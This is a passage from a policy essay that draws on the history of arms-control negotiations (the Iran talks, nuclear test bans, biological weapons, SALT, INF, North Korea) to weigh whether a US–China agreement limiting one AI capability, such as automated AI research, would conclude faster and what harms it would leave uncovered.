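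Threats may have swayed Iran less than the EU3 hoped. Ingram doubted that the Security Council would agree on sanctions, because Russia had an interest in supplying Iran's nuclear programme and both Russia and China wanted its oil and gas. He thought Iran knew this and might be tempted to call the Europeans' bluff. In 2003, fear of an American attack had helped produce an agreement in weeks. By 2005 the United States was fighting an insurgency in Iraq, and an attack must have looked less likely to Iran's leaders.

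These explanations overlap. A firm American promise might have made a cap of 3,000 centrifuges tolerable to both sides, or better incentives might have made Iran accept the Russian plan. But none of the explanations depends on the extra subjects having obstructed the talks. Nothing suggests that the parties would have agreed on enrichment by dropping terrorism, trade and aircraft parts, and the discussions of those subjects were going better than the one about centrifuges.

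### The lesson for AI

One could argue from the Iran talks that the United States and China should negotiate over one dangerous AI capability and leave everything else out, because Iran agreed quickly when the subject was one activity and refused a package. It is hard to find a named advocate of this argument. The column in The Korea Times that opposes a package deal on AI bases its case on the suspicion between Washington and Beijing instead.

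The forecast that Shapira reports from Jeremie and Edouard Harris's interviews with arms-control negotiators is not about how many subjects a treaty should cover, so it gives no reason to attribute this lesson from Iran to the Harrises or the negotiators.

People disagree about how much talks with Iran should cover. In *Why Iran talks should deal only with nuclear issues*, Kelanic (2026) advised the Trump administration in February 2026 to seek a nuclear-only agreement. She thought Iran's weakness gave the United States a chance to win stronger nuclear restrictions if it did not overload the talks with "extraneous demands". Two weeks earlier, Mousavian (2026), the official who had dismissed the American incentives in 2005, had argued the opposite in *Why Iran–US negotiations must move beyond a single-issue approach*. He wrote that the dispute had become a problem of security and geopolitics,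 and that effective talks would have to be comprehensive, direct and phased.

Kelanic's advice is about adding demands, but most of the subjects added in 2005 were benefits for Iran. Her argument therefore doesn't imply that the EU3 should have withdrawn their trade offer, and we can learn little from that offer's failure about the danger of overloading an agenda. "Nuclear-only" talks are also broader than talks on a single capability, since they could cover enrichment, reactors, inspections and fuel supply.

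The suspensions provide some evidence for starting with one activity. The two sides agreed on them quickly, and the second was more precise than the first because both sides had learned where the gaps were. For AI, this suggests that a temporary halt to one kind of research might be easier to agree on than a permanent settlement. But the suspensions were easy to reverse and required little of Iran, which kept its equipment, its staff and its legal claim. The long-term agreement covered more issues, but it also would have required Iran to give up enrichment for good, and that demand alone could explain why it failed when the suspensions succeeded. If the Europeans had asked for a permanent end to enrichment in October 2003 and offered nothing else, they would almost certainly have failed sooner.

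Enrichment also remained difficult in later negotiations. Days before a deadline in one later round, New Paradigms Forum's *Iranian Nuclear Negotiating and the World’s Nonproliferation “OODA Loop”* reported that Iran's future enrichment capacity was receiving the most attention of the unresolved questions. Other issues were also open, including how fast to lift sanctions. Limiting the talks to enrichment, the capability that mattered most, would have kept the hardest dispute while removing some of the concessions negotiators could offer to reach a compromise.

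A single case would be weak evidence even if it were easy to classify. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two views, that packages fail 80% of the time and that they fail 60% of the time, the same rate as narrow talks. One failed package raises the probability of the 80% view only from 50% to 57% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)). The Iranian case should change that probability even less, because it is unclear whether to count the August offer as a failed package or as a failed attempt to ban one capability.

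The parties' positions also differed from those of the United States and China today. Britain and France had nuclear weapons, and neither they nor Germany offered to give up any enrichment of their own. Iran said it only wanted to do what Britain, France, Brazil and Japan already did. Ingram expected a rule that applied to everyone to work better in the long run, although it would have required significant changes in established nuclear power programmes. A limit on automated AI research could bind both the United States and China from the start, which would remove the complaint about unequal rules. But if the limit preserved an American lead, China's leaders could still see it as similar to the demand that Iran refused. In July Xi Jinping objected to "placing one country's security over that of others".

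## Do narrower arms-control talks conclude sooner?

The Iran talks are only one case, but the Cold War provides three more. Each time, the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies spent years negotiating over a wide question and then signed a treaty on part of it. They banned most nuclear tests before they could agree to ban all of them, biological weapons before chemical ones, and one class of missile before they cut the others. These cases are the best evidence for narrow talks because much the same governments tried both a wider and a narrower agreement on the same danger.

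### The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963

American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958 on ending all nuclear tests. The main difficulty was detection, because instruments could pick up an explosion in the air from far away but could not easily tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders regarded such visits as spying. By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand from about 20 visits a year to seven, while the Soviet Union would allow two or three.

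Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text by 25 July. Khrushchev had also asked for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but he settled for a promise to discuss it.

Comparing ten days with almost five years leaves out earlier offers of a narrower ban and much of the drafting. President Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Khrushchev rejected it. Khrushchev rejected another such offer from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in September 1961. In August 1962 the two Western governments presented a full draft treaty covering the same three environments as the final one, and Moscow rejected that too. The negotiators could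 work from this draft during the ten days in Moscow.

The draft was already available in 1962, so its narrow scope can't explain why Khrushchev accepted the idea in 1963. By then, the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both leaders, the Soviet quarrel with China had become open, and both superpowers had just finished large series of atmospheric tests. Narrow scope still mattered, because Khrushchev was not ready to admit the inspectors that Washington wanted for a complete ban. Governments did not sign a comprehensive treaty until 1996. It can't take effect until 44 specific states ratify it, and some of them never have (Budlong, 2021, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*).

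### Biological weapons without chemical ones

Diplomats had long treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of both in war. In August 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states objected, partly because they feared that a separate treaty would remove the pressure to ban chemical weapons.

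In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons unilaterally. His advisers thought them slow and unpredictable in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty on biological weapons and presented a draft. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972, with an article committing its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons.

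The chemical weapons negotiations lasted another two decades. Armies held large stocks of these weapons and had plans for using them. Many of the ingredients also had industrial uses, so verifying a ban would require inspecting private factories. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, with an inspectorate to enforce it.

If negotiators had insisted on a joint treaty on biological and chemical weapons, the biological ban might have had to wait until 1993 as well. Separating the two may therefore have brought it forward by about 21 years. But the biological treaty was also much easier to conclude, because one superpower had already given up biological weapons and the text provided for no inspections. Adding inspections would have delayed it, and a chemical treaty might have been concluded sooner without them.

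### From the Reykjavik package to the missile treaty

When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, the Americans expected to discuss a modest deal on intermediate-range missiles and, according to *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013), were unprepared to discuss much else. Gorbachev brought a package that covered those missiles, long-range weapons, nuclear tests and weapons in space. He wanted Reagan to confine the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to shoot down missiles from space, to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the leaders went home without an agreement, although they had come close to agreeing to abolish whole classes of nuclear weapons.

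Gorbachev linked the subjects because he was offering missile cuts in exchange for limits on space weapons. Before the summit he told the Politburo that his main goal was to keep the arms race from entering a new stage, which the Soviet economy could not afford. On 28 February 1987 he dropped the link and offered to settle intermediate-range missiles separately. He and Reagan signed a treaty on those missiles on 8 December, but Gorbachev got no new limit on Reagan's space-weapons programme.

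Separate talks on intermediate-range missiles had already failed once, so the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev eventually signed is a less clear success for narrow talks than it appears. American and Soviet negotiators began the earlier talks in November 1981, and the Soviet side walked out two years later, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. Reagan's opening proposal in 1981, to eliminate the missiles altogether, was close to the final treaty.

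The treaty also built on the failed package. At Reykjavik the two leaders had largely agreed to remove the missiles from Europe and keep only 100 warheads each elsewhere, so the negotiators of 1987 could start from those terms. Nelson notes that some people credit the summit with laying the treaty's foundation, so the nine months after Gorbachev's change of mind are only part of the time it took to reach the treaty.

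### How long the narrow option had been available

In all three cases a Western government first proposed the narrower agreement, and Moscow rejected or resisted it for years. The table shows that delay separately from the bargaining that followed.

| Narrower agreement | West first proposed it | Moscow accepted the narrower approach | Signed | What became of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | April 1959 | July 1963 | August 1963 | Comprehensive ban signed in 1996, not in force |
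| Biological weapons ban | August 1968 | March 1971 | April 1972 | Chemical weapons ban signed in January 1993 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | November 1981 | February 1987 | December 1987 | Cuts in long-range weapons signed in July 1991; no new limit on space defences |

On average, the Soviets accepted about four years after the first proposal, and signature followed less than eight months later. A narrow agenda seems to have made bargaining quick once both sides wanted a deal, but it did much less to make them want one.

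The dates still support splitting a subject when a negotiator wants some limit soon. In each case, governments could sign the smaller treaty when they could not yet agree on the larger one, and the remaining part took at least three and a half more years. But the comparison doesn't show that talks on the hardest part would have gone faster on their own. Chemical weapons were a separate subject after 1972, and the talks still took 21 years.

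### Broad bargains that succeeded and narrow talks that stalled

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty covered several issues and took about three years to negotiate, from the first American draft in August 1965 to signature in July 1968. The superpowers' early drafts were mainly about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. States without such weapons wanted something in return, and in November 1965 the UN General Assembly called for a balance of obligations between the two groups. In the final text, members agreed to help with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament.

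Two disputes over the treaty's central purpose delayed it more than these additions did. Until late 1966 the superpowers could not agree whether NATO members such as West Germany could share control of nuclear weapons. They then argued over who would inspect civilian nuclear plants in Western Europe. A shorter treaty would also have had to settle both disputes. The promises to other states probably made the treaty easier to conclude, since it needed their signatures. These promises were also vague, especially the one on disarmament, so they required little of the superpowers at the time. The treaty has been in force since 1970, and Budlong counts 191 states that have joined.

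A wider agenda did not prevent a fairly quick result in the talks that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on missile defences alone, but Nixon would not sign one without some limit on offensive missiles. The two governments compromised in May 1971 and signed agreements on both in May 1972, two and a half years after the talks began. However, these talks linked two kinds of weapons, which is very different from linking weapons to trade.

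A treaty on one weapon can also attract supporters who want different things from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the missile-defence treaty served disarmament, a more stable balance, and American advantage at once. People who want disarmament often accept a limited measure as a step towards a larger one, but those who want a stable military balance tend to distrust partial measures because they want to control the whole technical problem. Narrowing a treaty can therefore reduce domestic support as well as domestic opposition.

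NATO and the Warsaw Pact held narrow talks on military forces in central Europe, which began in Vienna in October 1973 and ended in February 1989 without an agreement. The two sides could not agree on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had in the region. Western estimates were well over 100,000 higher than the Eastern figures, so equal ceilings would have required very different cuts depending on which figures were right.

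Nelson adds that senior leaders took little interest and that the proposals would not have done much for anyone's security. Over the years the negotiators shrank the proposals until they were close to a deal on token reductions, without the inspections and exchanges of information that might have made it worthwhile. On her account, part of the problem was that the talks were too narrow, because a small cut in one region did not address what worried both sides, a surprise attack from anywhere in Europe.

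The same alliances then negotiated the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 20 months, from March 1989 to November 1990. It covered territory from the Atlantic to the Urals and five kinds of equipment, including tanks and combat aircraft, and required detailed inspections. The wider scope may have helped, but communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe at the time and Gorbachev had already announced large cuts. As with the partial test ban, the politics changed along with the agenda, which makes this case weaker evidence about the effect of scope.

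A better comparison comes from the 1970s, before that upheaval. While the Vienna talks were stalling, 35 states negotiated the Helsinki Final Act on borders, trade, scientific exchange and human rights. They opened the formal conference in July 1973 and signed in August 1975. But the Final Act was not legally binding and did not require any government to give up weapons, so the Helsinki negotiators had an easier task than those in Vienna, despite their longer agenda.

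The September 2005 statement on North Korea also came quickly for such a broad text, about two years after China, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and North Korea began talks in August 2003. North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes. The other governments offered energy, economic cooperation and steps towards normal relations, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking. The six governments agreed to carry all this out in stages, "commitment for commitment, action for action", but set no dates.

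Within a day, North Korea put the agreement in doubt by saying it would not disarm until it received a civilian nuclear reactor, although the agreement only promised to discuss one "at an appropriate time". A financial dispute did further damage. Just before the agreement, the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and about $25 million of North Korean funds were soon frozen there. North Korea stayed away from the talks for most of the next year and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

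The bank was not part of the bargain, so leaving finance off the agenda did not protect the talks. The parties were also able to sign before settling who would act first, because the promise about the reactor was vague. Negotiators could leave the same gap in a treaty covering a single AI capability. The North Korean case shows that a broad agreement can be reached quickly and be fragile, but this one was fragile at least partly because the parties had settled so little.

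### Counting the talks that failed

Nelson collected data on 43 arms-control negotiations from 1945 to 2010, including ones that failed. Students at Berkeley and research interns recorded what each side wanted, how long the talks lasted and what any agreement contained. Thirty-five of the negotiations (81%) produced an agreement. Multilateral talks reached agreement slightly more often than bilateral ones, in 19 of 22 cases compared with 16 of 21.

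She also compares talks about weapons alone with talks that covered both weapons limits and transparency measures, such as inspections and exchanges of military data. Some negotiations fit neither group.

| Aim of the talks | Ended in agreement | Agreements later violated |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons only | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Conventional weapons only | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 with known results |
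| Transparency only | 7 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Weapons limits and transparency | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Adding transparency did not make talks fail more often in this sample. It did not make them noticeably slower either, since most negotiations of every type ended within four years. Nelson had argued that simple limits on weapons are easier to agree on, but she concedes that it would be "an overstatement" to claim that her data support this. The data give somewhat more support to the idea that combined agreements hold better, with 14% violated, compared with 27% of nuclear-only agreements. But the sample has so few treaties that one more violation would have raised the rate for combined agreements to 29%.

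The comparison has other weaknesses. Nelson warns that the categories may contain coding problems and says a second round of coding would have been ideal. She also rounded each negotiation up to a whole year, so ten days of talks in Moscow would count the same as a full year of bargaining. Durations this coarse can't show whether a narrow agenda saves a few months.

More importantly, the data contain very few multi-issue packages. Nelson left out negotiations whose aims went well beyond arms control, such as those on the Antarctic Treaty, and most of the remaining talks concerned one kind of weapon or military activity. Several of these failed, including the Vienna talks, the 1958 conference on surprise attack, and talks in the late 1970s on arms sales, anti-satellite weapons and a complete test ban. These failures show that limiting talks to a single subject does not guarantee agreement,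 but the sample has too few packages to show whether they do better.

The count also depends on how negotiations are divided. Nelson lists Reykjavik and the missile treaty separately, so one line of bargaining counts as a broad failure followed by a narrow success. She also lists the two agreements that Nixon insisted on linking in 1972 separately, so one linked bargain counts as two narrow successes. Both choices are reasonable for her purposes, but they make linkage look worse than it was.

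### Trade offers in alliance talks

The most direct statistical test of linkage comes from military alliances. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) studied alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 to see whether offering to include trade made agreement more likely. Existing databases list only signed alliances, so he collected new data on failed talks and combined them with a standard treaty database.

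He then used matching, which compares cases that are similar in other respects. For example, a researcher might pair two negotiations in which a great power sought an alliance with a weaker neighbour against a common enemy, but only one included a trade offer. If the talks with trade offers succeed more often across many such pairs, the offers are a more plausible cause. Poast found that trade offers "did substantially increase the probability of agreement". He also suggests that linkage helps explain why states have usually kept their alliance commitments.

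Poast's result is better evidence than a list of famous treaties, but it covers only trade offers, which usually benefit at least one party. It therefore supports adding side payments to a negotiation. It provides little evidence about the effect of adding demands, such as asking China to accept limits on military AI as well as on automated research.

Matching also cannot adjust for differences that researchers cannot measure. A government might offer trade because its leaders already badly want the alliance, or because private conversations have convinced them that the other side is close to signing. Trade offers would then be correlated with success without causing all of it.

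Alliances also differ from arms limits because allies want to be stronger against someone else, so trade that enriches one also helps the other. Rivals negotiating a limit on AI would worry that trade might strengthen the country they are trying to restrain, especially if it included advanced chips. An offer of farm goods or lower tariffs on clothing would be closer to the trade that Poast studied.

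### Which agreements last

Nelson mainly argues that narrow agreements are less durable. To test this, she scored each of the 35 agreements from 0 to 7, with one point for being broad and one for each of six other features, including verification, data exchanges and regular review conferences. States were less likely to withdraw from agreements that scored 4 or more.

Only one of the seven points is for breadth, so a treaty on a single weapon could score 6 if it had all the other features. The result is therefore much better evidence for inspections and regular contact than for putting more issues in a treaty. Nelson also had few endings to study, since 24 of the 35 agreements were still in force when she wrote. Some of those that had ended were meant to be temporary, such as the 1972 limit on offensive missiles, which expired after five years.

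Budlong studied how the design of arms-control agreements affects how long they last. She found that they last longest when at least one member has nuclear weapons and when they contain no provisions for transferring technology. She suggests that such provisions may complicate an agreement or turn out to be empty promises. Offering chips or computing power in return for limits on AI could carry the same risks. However, only a few agreements in her data had these provisions, and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has lasted more than 50 years despite its promise of help with civilian technology.

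Budlong also found that agreements without verification tended to last longer, the opposite of what Nelson's score would suggest. Part of the explanation may be that she measured how long agreements lasted, not whether members complied. Members of a treaty without inspectors have fewer occasions to accuse one another and walk out. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, even though the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years.

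A comparison of 22 conventional arms agreements in Europe, from the peace treaties after the First World War to the Minsk agreements over Ukraine, looks for combinations of features associated with success or failure. It scores each agreement mainly on how long it lasted and whether its members went to war, and rates 13 as full successes and four as complete failures. Agreements tended to do badly when great-power rivals limited their national forces without giving an outside body a strong role in carrying out the agreement. The London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the intermediate-range missile treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe fit this pattern most closely.

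Four older agreements did well without an outside body, including those that kept soldiers off the Åland Islands and Spitsbergen. They were narrow because each applied to a small area, and the powers gave up little by keeping their forces out of it. The naval treaties were also narrow, covering only warships, but they restricted forces that the rivals considered vital. Success in these cases seems to depend more on what states had to give up than on how many subjects they discussed. This is tentative because each group contains so few agreements, and the missile treaty, though in the failing group, scores slightly closer to success than to failure. The comparison also leaves out talks that never produced an agreement, so it can't show which kinds of negotiation conclude.

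### Easy subjects and missing failures

When negotiators divide a subject, they usually separate the part they can already settle from the part they can't. Suppose the easy half takes one year to settle and the hard half takes 20, whether or not negotiators combine them. A treaty covering both halves then takes 20 years, while a treaty on the easy half takes one. Someone comparing the two treaties would conclude that narrow talks are 20 times as fast, although narrowing the agenda did nothing to speed up the hard half. The talks on biological and chemical weapons come close to this example.

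Missing records can create a similar illusion. In a hypothetical set of 100 narrow talks and 100 package talks, 40 of each succeed, and historians know about every success. They also know about 90% of the failed packages, because leaders tend to discuss these at well-publicised summits, but only half of the failed narrow talks, many of which are quiet conversations between officials. The recorded success rate would be 57% for narrow talks (40 out of 70) and 43% for packages (40 out of 94), even though the true rate for both is 40%. The actual bias could instead favour packages, if failed attempts to add trade or security to a negotiation went unrecorded.

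The effects of outside events are even harder to separate from those of scope. Nelson reports that Daniel Druckman's study of 34 international negotiations found security talks especially prone to sudden changes caused by events elsewhere, and that these changes often helped the parties agree. Governments may also change the agenda because of such events. When Gorbachev separated the missile talks from the rest of his package, he was under economic pressure and already wanted a breakthrough. It is impossible to say how much of the treaty's speed came from the smaller agenda and how much from his need for an agreement.

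The limits that governments reached quickly after agreeing to split a subject mostly covered weapons they valued little or activities they could monitor from a distance. Automated AI research looks more like chemical weapons or underground nuclear tests, the harder subjects that negotiators left for later, because it has military value and inspectors would probably need access to private laboratories. A rule against AI control of nuclear launch is closer to the biological weapons ban, which was one of the limits reached quickly.

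## Harms that a narrow agreement leaves uncovered

A limit on one activity can have three drawbacks. Some harms continue because the agreement never addressed them. Governments or companies may shift their effort to activities the agreement doesn't limit. And people who believe they have dealt with a danger may stop pressing for further limits. These count as drawbacks of a narrow agreement only if governments could have reached a wider one at the time.

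### Underground tests after 1963

The partial test ban of 1963 left underground tests legal. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 568 nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union through the end of 1963 and 1,177 afterwards. The average rose from about 30 a year before the treaty to about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, when American testing stopped. The treaty ended fallout from American, British and Soviet open-air tests, but it did little to slow the development of new warheads, which was the purpose of most tests.

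The shift to underground testing is clearest on the Soviet side, with two underground tests before 1964 and 494 after. The United States had already begun to shift by 1962, when 57 of its 96 tests were underground. The fallout problem did not disappear completely, because underground explosions in both countries sometimes released radioactive gases that crossed borders, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013). France and China also carried out 69 atmospheric tests from 1964 to 1980, but they had stayed out of the treaty, so banning more kinds of tests would not have stopped them.

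It is harder to show that the 1963 treaty reduced political pressure. Fallout had made testing a public health issue, and most people had less to fear from explosions underground. In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, recalls that this ban failed at home through "indifference", although the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspections for the first time. The United States did not ratify it until 1990. But Kissinger says détente was in trouble by then, so the 1963 treaty may have had little to do with the ban's failure.

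The two sides probably could not have agreed to ban all nuclear tests in 1963, because they had not resolved their dispute over inspections. Pressure on both sides to keep testing also shaped the treaty, according to Burr and Montford (2003). They had come closer to a compromise in early 1960, when Eisenhower offered to ban all but the smaller underground tests and the Soviet Union accepted the outline. That May, the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where the leaders might have settled the matter collapsed.

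### Warheads after the 1972 limits on launchers

The agreement on offensive missiles that Nixon signed in 1972 froze the number of launchers for five years. The United States kept 1,054 silos for long-range missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618, but the agreement did not cover bombers or limit warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. By then, MIRV technology allowed a single missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target.

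The United States and the Soviet Union each had about 2,200 warheads on land-based missiles in 1975, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010). By 1980 the American total had not changed, but the Soviet Union had 5,630 warheads on about 1,400 missiles. The Pentagon's published estimates for all strategic forces, including submarines and bombers, show American warheads rising from 5,700 in mid-1972 to 9,000 at the start of 1981, and Soviet warheads from 2,500 to 7,000.

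Multiple warheads also made a crisis more dangerous. If destroying a silo takes two warheads and every missile carries ten, one missile can destroy five silos holding 50 warheads, so each side has a reason to fire first. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how the Soviet build-up made Americans feel vulnerable and led to a massive American build-up in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

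The magazine argues that the limit on launchers hastened all this, because the logical response was to put more warheads on each launcher. It concedes that the superpowers would probably have adopted multiple warheads eventually, and the United States began deploying them in 1970, two years before the agreement. During the talks the Soviet Union was also building 200 to 300 missiles a year. Another five years at that rate would have added 1,000 to 1,500 missiles, many of which could later have carried several warheads each. The total might have been higher without the agreement.

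In June 1969, Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His alternative, "Stop Where We Are", would have frozen launchers and banned multiple warheads and missile defences. Kieninger (2016) shows in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that Nixon forbade Smith to present it. Nixon later approved a proposal to ban multiple warheads that included on-site inspections, which he and Kissinger expected the Soviets to reject.

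Participants gave the Soviet Union more of the blame. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing points, records that Washington wanted to limit testing and deployment, while Moscow wanted to limit production and deployment without inspectors. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger claims that the Soviets ignored American hints about a ban. Kieninger's documents cast doubt on that claim because they show that the White House denied its delegation the authority to explore Soviet views.

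In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Michael Krepon argues that a ban on MIRV flight tests did not require inspectors, because each side could have monitored it from outside the other's territory. He also thinks that hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs. William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, called the refusal to ban them the key decision of the talks, but doubted that Nixon could have overcome the Pentagon and then persuaded Moscow.

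Delay made a ban on multiple warheads harder. The talks should have opened in the autumn of 1968 but did not begin until November 1969. By then the United States had successfully tested multiple warheads, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. A ban on tests would then have left the Soviets behind. A wider agreement was technically possible but politically doubtful, and since neither side seriously tried for one, nobody can say how close it was. In *The Lure & Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016), edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin believe such an agreement would have made the rivalry far less intense. In their account, negotiators did not begin to reverse the damage until 1991.

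### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Soviet biological programme is a different kind of failure, because the 1972 convention banned everything the programme did but did not provide for inspections. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the work, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

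Separating biological from chemical weapons may have reduced the pressure to add inspections for biological weapons later. Negotiators did not begin work on an inspection system for the biological convention until 1995, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The chemical weapons treaty has had inspectors from the beginning because governments refused to sign without them. However, American officials doubted that inspectors could find a hidden biological laboratory and worried about commercial secrets, and they would have had those objections even if the 1972 convention had covered both kinds of weapons.

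A biological weapons ban with strong inspections was almost certainly unattainable in 1972, because the Soviet Union rejected intrusive inspection of its military sites. The realistic alternative was to keep biological and chemical weapons in the same negotiations and wait for an agreement, possibly until 1993. Waiting would have left the Soviet biological weapons programme legal, and it's hard to see how that would have made the programme smaller.

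### North Korea's second route to a bomb

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea stopped operating its small reactor at Yongbyon and the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel, and it stopped building two larger reactors. In return, it would receive 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and, later, two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. The agreement offered North Korea several kinds of benefits but froze only its plutonium route to a bomb.

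Inspectors watched the frozen sites for eight years. During that time North Korea secretly acquired equipment for enriching uranium, partly from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2002 American officials confronted it with their evidence. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries, and by January 2003 North Korea had expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the nonproliferation treaty. It then extracted enough plutonium for roughly five bombs from about 8,000 stored fuel rods. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges.

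This looks like displacement, but North Korea might have wanted a second route even without a freeze. The agreement also addressed enrichment indirectly, by committing North Korea to take steps towards implementing a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced enrichment plants. But negotiators lacked a way to check, because a centrifuge plant can sit inside an ordinary building, while plutonium production requires a large reactor at a known site.

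North Korea was unlikely to accept inspections across the whole country, even if the United States had demanded them. The crisis had begun in 1993 when North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites. The freeze was still valuable despite the gap. American officials estimated that the two larger reactors could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and North Korea never finished them.

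In all these cases, the missing term concerned the same danger as the agreement. A limit on warheads would have filled the gap in the 1972 agreement, but a trade deal would not. The cases therefore support covering the nearest substitutes for a limited activity much more than they support adding unrelated subjects.

### What a limit on automated AI research would leave

Suppose the United States and China agree that AI systems may not carry out AI research without close human direction, and both comply. The main benefit would be a lower chance that AI improves so fast that people lose control of it. The table compares the harms this agreement would leave uncovered with those that a limit on AI help for biological weapons would leave uncovered. The entries are rough judgements.

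| Harm | With a limit on automated AI research | With a limit on biological help |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | Covered | Not covered |
| Biological misuse | Current models remain; stronger ones may come later | Covered where developers control access |
| Cyberattacks | Current models remain; stronger ones may come later | Not covered |
| Military use | Not covered, though new capabilities may come later | Not covered, apart from biological weapons |
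| Job loss | Possibly slower | Not covered |
| Concentration of power | Could delay it or protect today's leaders | Not covered |
| Models already released | Not covered | Cannot be recalled |

The indirect benefits would depend on how much the limit slowed progress. The waiting period that Lifland's group modelled, for example, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by only a few months. Workers would have a little longer to adjust, but the agreement would give them no income or retraining.

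Concentration of power needs separate treatment, because keeping AI under control does not prevent it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that whoever controlled a superintelligent system would gain unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive. A limit on automated research might delay such a system, but it could also make the problem worse. If only a few approved laboratories could do the most advanced research, their lead might become permanent. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, favours building the means to slow AI down, but worries that many international schemes would centralise development and concentrate power, or give up ground to authoritarian governments.

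AI companies could easily redirect their efforts, because they would keep their staff and chips. They could hire more human researchers, train larger models by existing methods, or use the chips for cyber operations and military work. Carlsmith also warns of an "overhang", in which progress builds up during a period of restraint and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it. If the agreement ended after five years, companies could automate research using many more chips than they had when it began.

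How much the lost political pressure matters depends partly on whether self-improvement is the greatest danger. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that it is less likely than most people assume and that, if so, regulators should concentrate more on other risks. His argument is about what AI systems would choose to do, and a company could still order them to improve their successors. Even so, if he is right, governments could devote years of diplomacy to self-improvement while doing little about biological or cyber misuse.

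### What a limit on biological help would leave

A limit on biological help would cause less displacement among the leading companies, since few of them earn much from questions that only a weapon-maker would ask. The people it was meant to stop could switch more easily, either to open models already on their own computers or to specialised scientific software that a rule for general-purpose models might miss. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery model had generated about 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours after they set it to favour toxicity instead of avoiding it. A rule written only for chatbots would not have covered that model, although the molecules were chemical rather than biological agents, and making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules.

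The limit would not slow automated AI research, and voters who had heard that governments had "dealt with" AI catastrophe might see action on that research as less urgent. The limit could equally create officials and testing bodies with an interest in going further. The historical cases do not show which effect would be larger.

### Poorer countries and the public

Governments of poorer countries have mostly asked for access to AI and to the skills, data and computing power needed to use it. More than 140 states co-sponsored a Chinese-drafted UN resolution on these subjects in July 2024. Later that year, a UN advisory body counted 118 countries that took part in none of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. A deal between the United States and China on automated research would give these countries neither access nor a vote, though they would still benefit if it prevented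 a worldwide disaster.

A limit on biological help might matter more to them, because an epidemic can do great damage where hospitals are scarce. But if the two powers enforced it by restricting open models, developers who cannot afford the leading commercial systems would lose a cheap alternative. Negotiators could reduce that loss by restricting only models that failed a biological test.

Public concerns are also broader than those of most treaty advocates. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The question did not compare job loss with catastrophe, so it doesn't show which worries them more. Still, a voter concerned mainly about jobs would get little from either agreement.

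### When a partial limit is enough

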